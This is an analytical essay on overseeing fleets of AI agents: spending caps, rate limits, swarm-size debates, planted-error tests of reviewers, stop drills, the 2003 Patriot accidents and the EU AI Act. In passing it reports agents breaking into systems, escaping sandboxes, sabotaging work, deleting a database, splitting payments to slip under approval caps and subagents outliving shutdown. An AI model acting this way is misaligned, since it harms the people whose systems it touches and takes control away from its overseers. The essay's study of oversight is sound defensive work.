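Bengt Holmström began another line of work in 1977, on which decisions a principal should allow when an agent is better informed but biased and the principal can't pay the agent according to the result. The answer is often to let the agent choose freely within an interval.

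Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always prefers to spend $100 more, and the company's loss grows with the square of the error. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) restates the general condition for the best cap: it should equal the average of the right amounts in the cases where the cap limits the agent's spending. Here the best cap is $900, which is the $1,000 maximum minus the agent's $100 bias.

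With a cap of $900, the agent overspends by $100 whenever the right amount is below $800. When the right amount is above $800, the agent spends $900, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little, but right on average. The table compares the company's average loss, on a scale where a constant error of $100 counts as 100.

| Agent's bias | Best cap | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss if the company always spends $500 |
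|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $900 | 100 | 87 | 833 |
| $300 | $700 | 900 | 540 | 833 |

When the agent's bias is small, the cap helps a little, and taking the decision away from the agent would be a serious mistake. When the bias is large, an uncapped agent does worse than a fixed amount, but a capped agent still does better than the fixed amount. If the bias reached $500, the company might as well decide for itself.

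*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that letting an agent choose freely between a lower and an upper limit is best when its preferences are close enough to the principal's. The principal must also be able to commit to the limits. Software can keep to them better than a manager whom staff can talk into exceptions, at least if nobody changes the setting. The paper's model also excludes bonuses, which fits AI agents well.

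The theory also assumes that the company knows the agent's bias, but nobody can measure a language model's bias across all the situations it may meet. In some of the theory's models, if the bias changes sharply with the situation, the best rule is a choice between two fixed options. The theory usually deals with a single number, such as a price, whereas a coding agent chooses among countless commands that have no natural order. It also assumes that the agent stays within the limits, but Anthropic reports that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

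The agent may not know the right answer either, and Ball and Gao study an agent that has to make an effort to find it. In that case, an interval of allowed values can be the wrong rule because it lets the agent pick a safe middle value without investigating, and the best rule may forbid middle values. For instance, a support agent that can always give an unhappy customer $50 has little reason to read the complaint, but it might read it if the only choices were nothing or $100. It is an open question whether language models respond to limits this way.

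The theory also sets the cap for a single decision and doesn't account for thousands made in a row. With a $900 cap, an agent could spend $90,000 in 100 purchases, so the company that accepts a loss of $50,000 would have to lower the cap to $500 or the rate to about five and a half purchases a minute.

### Should large swarms be illegal?

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, wants to limit the number of agents directly. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that large swarms "should be outlawed", and he thinks people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He points to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, and to other intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026. He also rejects having agents monitor one another, because nobody has yet worked out how to do it reliably.

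The investigation at OpenAI supports his point about monitoring. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the outside investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. One person spending a minute on each message and file would have needed almost 1,200 hours, without reading any transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI, and one of them half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

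In contrast, the thousand-agent proof by Martin and his colleagues at Anthropic suggests that containment and a checkable goal matter more than the number of agents. But the evidence is one successful run, which its developer calls a toy experiment, in a field where mistakes are unusually easy to detect. Planned containment can also fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated.

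The number of agents does matter in one respect, because the more agents run, the more likely it is that at least one finds a way out of its sandbox. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with ten agents and 70% with 1,200. Running ten agents 120 times also gives 70%, and a law against large swarms would allow that. A swarm differs from these repeated runs in that the first agent to escape can tell the others.

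How much this matters is uncertain. Anderson notes that an agent probably had to be looking for ways to cheat already before it would find the other agents' message board. Small groups and single agents can also misbehave. Anthropic saw sabotage with only three copies of a model given conflicting instructions, and a single agent deleted PocketOS's database.

A limit of ten agents is also arbitrary. The fan-out formula gives ten for agents that work for 36 minutes between four-minute checks. Ten agents that each act every five seconds take 120 actions a minute, while 1,000 agents that each act once an hour take about 17. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that the number of subordinates a manager can handle depends on the task and on how serious mistakes are.

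Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, takes the third position that the conditions and incentives agents share need as much investment as making each model safe. Even well-behaved agents may lose out to agents that ignore the rules, just as fishing boats that turn back for whales lose the catch to rivals that don't. This matters most where agents belong to different owners, since a cap or sandbox that one owner applies to its own agents would help little there.

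An inspector could check compliance with Davenport's proposal fairly easily if the law defined an agent clearly. For a coordinator with one fleet, though, limiting the number of agents is a poor substitute for limiting what they can do and how fast. Davenport's caution seems right for a large swarm with a vague goal on the open internet, because it lacks the containment and checkable goal of Martin's team.

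### What tight limits cost

Rate limits slow agents down. At 10 actions a minute, a fleet would need 100 hours to update 60,000 records, a job it could otherwise finish in half an hour. MIT Sloan reports Davenport's view that keeping a person in the loop undermines the productivity expected of agents, and a strict rate limit can do the same.

Under the formula, reducing the worst harm per action or the stop latency allows a higher limit without a larger loss. If good backups cut the worst harm per action from $500 to $5, the limit rises to 1,000 actions a minute and the job takes an hour. Alternatively, cutting the stop latency from ten minutes to one raises the limit to 100 actions a minute. Either change is a better reason to raise the limit than the agents' good behavior so far.

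Agents may also split work to fit under a cap. If refunds above $500 need approval, an agent can issue a $1,200 refund as three payments of $400. It may do this without bad intent, since splitting a task into smaller steps is often good practice. The remedy is to add up payments to the same customer or for the same purpose across all the agents, as European regulators now expect trading firms to do with the parts of a large order. The total should cover a period long enough that agents can't easily avoid the cap by waiting between payments, but short enough that it doesn't block honest repeat business.

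A rate limit that slows harmful actions can also slow the repair. Suppose an agent has exposed 5,000 customers' passwords and the company wants to reset them all. At 10 a minute, this would take more than eight hours, during which a thief could use the passwords not yet reset. The coordinator can keep a separate allowance for a few actions that mainly reduce harm, such as cancelling orders, revoking access or restoring a saved version. Ordinary work shouldn't be able to use up this allowance, and a command to stop the agents should be exempt from rate limits.

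The emergency allowance should stay narrow, because a hurried repair can add to the damage, as it did at Knight. If people need to raise a limit for some other reason, the increase can expire after an hour, so nobody has to remember to lower it.

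## How can one tell whether oversight is real?

In this section, the coordinator is an organisation that employs human reviewers. The organisation has to measure what its reviewers achieve to find out whether they could stop a problem before the loss exceeds the limit it accepted in advance.

### Six measurements

Each of these numbers can reveal weak oversight, but each can also look good for the wrong reason.

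| Measurement | What a bad value looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reviewers never see some kinds of risky action | Full coverage may consist of six-second glances |
| Age of the oldest request in the queue | Longer than the time in which someone could undo the action | Reviewers can empty the queue by approving everything |
| Time spent per review | Too short to read the request | The reviewer may open a request and then do something else |
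| Share of requests refused | Close to zero, or falling as the load rises | A 1% rate may mean good agents or an absent reviewer |
| Share of planted errors caught | Drops sharply when reviewers are busy | The errors may be easy, or obviously fake |
| Time to halt the fleet in an unannounced drill | Longer than the stop latency used to set the rate limit | Staff may have guessed that a drill was coming |

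People may review only a tiny share of agents' work even where automatic monitoring is extensive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses published figures for Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review around 50, or at most one in a million of all transcripts. Other models filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 are far from a random sample, but Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the steps after flagging.

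The right level of coverage depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The time a reviewer spends is a better sign of real oversight than the reviewer's confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a silent defect in an agent's code spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. Of those who missed a defect, 79% still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. People who fixed one also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A dashboard that measures attention by counting keystrokes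 could therefore classify the most careful reviewers as idle.

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose a reviewer refuses ten requests in 1,000, or 1%, and all ten refusals are correct. To estimate how many bad requests got through, the organisation can plant 50 errors and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 40, or 80%, there were probably about 12 or 13 bad requests and two or three got through. If the reviewer catches only five, the same ten refusals mean there were probably about 100 bad requests and 90 got through.

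### Planting errors

The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, but the share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An organisation could therefore get a high or low score by choosing which errors to plant. Even a perfect score on ten planted errors is weak evidence, since a reviewer who misses a quarter of errors would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

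*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, suggests that testers either invent failures, so that they know the right answer in advance, or reuse past cases. Someone first judges each past case with plenty of time, and the testers then compare those judgments with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The software has to block any action planted for the test, even if the reviewer approves it, or the test may cause a real accident.

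Other industries already test people with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite American airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. AI companies have let outsiders attack their automatic monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands comes closest, but the people who took it were paid testers, not the company's safety reviewers.

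People may also look harder when they suspect a test, and that alertness may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's first attempt at the previous task had visibly failed its checks. When a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop may be exaggerated, but it is a reason to spread planted errors thinly through ordinary work. Planting ten in one afternoon would mostly measure how well reviewers do after the first error has made them alert.

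*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives no credit for human oversight unless someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. It also counts false interventions, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error. If the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, the claim of oversight fails outright.

### Limits on the reviewer's load

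An organisation should act when measurements show that its oversight is failing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes reviewer capacity thresholds, which limit work to what a reviewer can sustain in a given period and are set separately for each level of risk. The organisation tracks the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per review, the shares of requests that reviewers escalate or overrule, and the share of planted errors they catch. When the load passes the threshold, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

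Suppose a reviewer can check 30 requests an hour, and the organisation sets the threshold at 24 to keep the queue short. If the agents start sending 40, the system can slow them to 24 an hour or pause the agents responsible for the least important 16. A second reviewer would raise the threshold to 48, but only if a trained person is free. Without a threshold, the reviewer has to hurry to keep up with the agents.

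The threshold for requests per hour should come from a test. The organisation can plant errors in the requests while reviewers handle 10, 20 and 30 an hour, then set the threshold below the rate at which they start to miss many more errors. If managers instead base it on how many requests they need reviewed, reviewers may have to work too fast to catch errors.

So far the evidence for such thresholds is mostly indirect. Naito cites the case of hurried patent examiners, which suggests that capping reviewers' load would protect quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. Many organisations evidently accept frequent stops already. But a fixed limit of ten steps doesn't adjust to how busy the reviewer is, so a hundred agents that each stop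 after ten steps can still overload one reviewer.

A capacity threshold would matter most in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that normally reviews 50 a week. At that pace, the team would need almost two years to clear the backlog. It could surely work faster, but perhaps not fast enough. With a threshold, the agents would slow down or pause while the team caught up, instead of continuing to act and produce more flags.

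### What a reviewer needs to see

None of the six numbers directly measures whether reviewers understand what the agents did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. Testers can time the reconstruction and score its accuracy.

Passi and Singh studied this kind of understanding through fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's scientists examine the agents' outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching them continuously. That is how they found the agent that had let one fruit fly represent a whole group.

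In another task, an agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong. Checking the plot takes much less time than reading the agent's log, but it requires someone who knows how flies walk.

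Even that check can miss a subtle error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that carelessly passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. A laboratory would learn more about its oversight by planting this error than by removing a file.

Passi and Singh distinguish auditing an agent's work afterward, monitoring it during the work, and steering it by setting its instructions and limits beforehand. All three have drawbacks. Scientists debated, for example, how much of the method to write into the agent's instructions. Too little detail might lead the agent to guess wrongly, but too much would mean that they, and other scientists who used the agent, had to do the hard part themselves.

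The recommendations are for companies that build agents and organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain how to restrict an agent before it starts, and choose what to show according to the task and the user's expertise. Deployers should secure access to incident logs and the right to an independent review before they adopt a system. They should also give overseers time and training, and specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun. Individual users, teams and the organisation each need their own review procedures.

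Passi and Singh warn that without such support, an overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. The fieldwork shows in detail how oversight fails, but not how often. The scientists were experts whose job was to find an agent's mistakes, so ordinary users would probably find fewer. The recommendations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

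### Stop drills

Pistillo and colleagues propose timing how long the monitor takes to flag an agent's action, how long a person then takes to review the flag, and how long the remedy takes after that. They describe an incident at OpenAI in which the first stage took 15 minutes, the second took three minutes, and staff then needed another two and a half hours to stop the run. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review, so someone who measured only how fast the alert reached a person would have rated this oversight as excellent. Over the whole delay, a fleet of a hundred agents that each act every five seconds would take about 200,000 actions.

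An unannounced drill can measure all three stages together. Someone outside the team starts a harmless simulated fault at a random hour and measures the time from the first wrong action until the last agent has stopped. If the drill begins with an order to stop, it leaves out the time people need to notice the fault, diagnose it and decide, which may be most of the total. A fast response in one drill on a weekday afternoon is also weak evidence of how fast the response would be on a Sunday night.

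The testers should count the agents still running instead of relying on the control panel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when someone terminates an orchestrator, its subagents may keep running unnoticed. It recommends passing the shutdown signal to every subagent and giving agents a maximum lifespan in case the signal doesn't arrive. A drill that stops only the orchestrator could report a shutdown time of two seconds while the other agents keep working.

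### The Patriot missiles in 2003

Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war show that people can have the authority to stop a machine but not the ability. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. That spring, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the Patriot's signal, had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method. Much of its communications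 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew launched the missile themselves, so they had more than a veto. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

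After this accident, commanders tried to give themselves a second look by keeping the launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing even in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

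An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. The officer had the authority to abort, but either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do, and had very little time to find out.

To be able to stop a machine, a supervisor needs evidence that it might be wrong and must know what each control does. It also helps to know how often the machine raises false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 friendly flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If the Patriot missile-defense system had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, false alarms would have been as common as real attacks. The Patriot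 crews' training had hardly covered false alarms.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with better displays and training to support it. The Air Force went further after the second accident and barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission. That made another such accident less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to request permission.

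### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to competent, trained people with enough authority.

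These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment tools, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For high-risk AI that forms part of another product, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

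Article 14 sets no maximum time for stopping a system and no maximum workload for an overseer. The word "effectively" arguably implies both limits, because nobody can effectively oversee an agent that does damage in seconds if they need an hour to react. But a company would have to work out the numbers itself, and a regulator might disagree with them. EU law can be more exact when regulators know the setting well, as with the five-second limit for alerts about trading algorithms.

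The Act was not written specifically for agents, and scholars are working out how it applies to them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a high-risk agent needs effective oversight like any other high-risk system. If reacting to the agent's actions isn't enough, its maker may have to design it so that people can also set limits in advance. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who would be responsible for setting those limits. Article 14 doesn't apply to an agent that isn't high-risk, however fast it acts.

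*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into a checklist: who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens, and whether the overseers are trained to recognise the risks. These questions help a company design a system, but the company could answer all of them well and still give one recruiter 600 applications an hour to review.

### When the measurement becomes the goal

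The strongest argument against measuring oversight is that people will learn to produce good numbers. A reviewer with a target for refusals can refuse a few harmless requests each day. A team with a target for review time can leave requests open during lunch. Managers can plant easy errors or hint that a drill is coming. The organisation then has paperwork showing that its oversight works. This may be worse than having no numbers, because people stop worrying.

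*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army evaluated Patriot missile crews on routine drills, and that crews who did well believed they were ready for combat. Two of the Patriot crews' 11 engagements in Iraq hit friendly aircraft. Rules required "positive human control", but Hawley later wrote that officials claimed to meet this requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

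One way to tell is to measure results that are hard to fake. A crew can rehearse a drill but not a fault it has never seen, so the Defense Science Board wanted training to include "unbriefed surprises". Planted errors are also hard to rehearse for if the testers keep changing them. Combining measurements helps too, because cheating on one tends to worsen another. For example, leaving requests open increases waiting times, and refusing requests at random raises the number of false interventions.

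*R-BED* does not accept an organisation's measurements of its own oversight as support for a claim with serious consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping and requiring reviewers to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. If writing a reason adds 30 seconds to a two-minute review, a reviewer can check only 24 requests an hour instead of 30, and some reviewers will soon paste in the same sentence every time.

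These replies make cheating harder, but they don't ensure that anyone acts on an honest result. Years before the war, operational tests showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training didn't cover the problem. A capacity threshold that automatically slows the agents is harder to ignore than a report, though someone can still raise the threshold.
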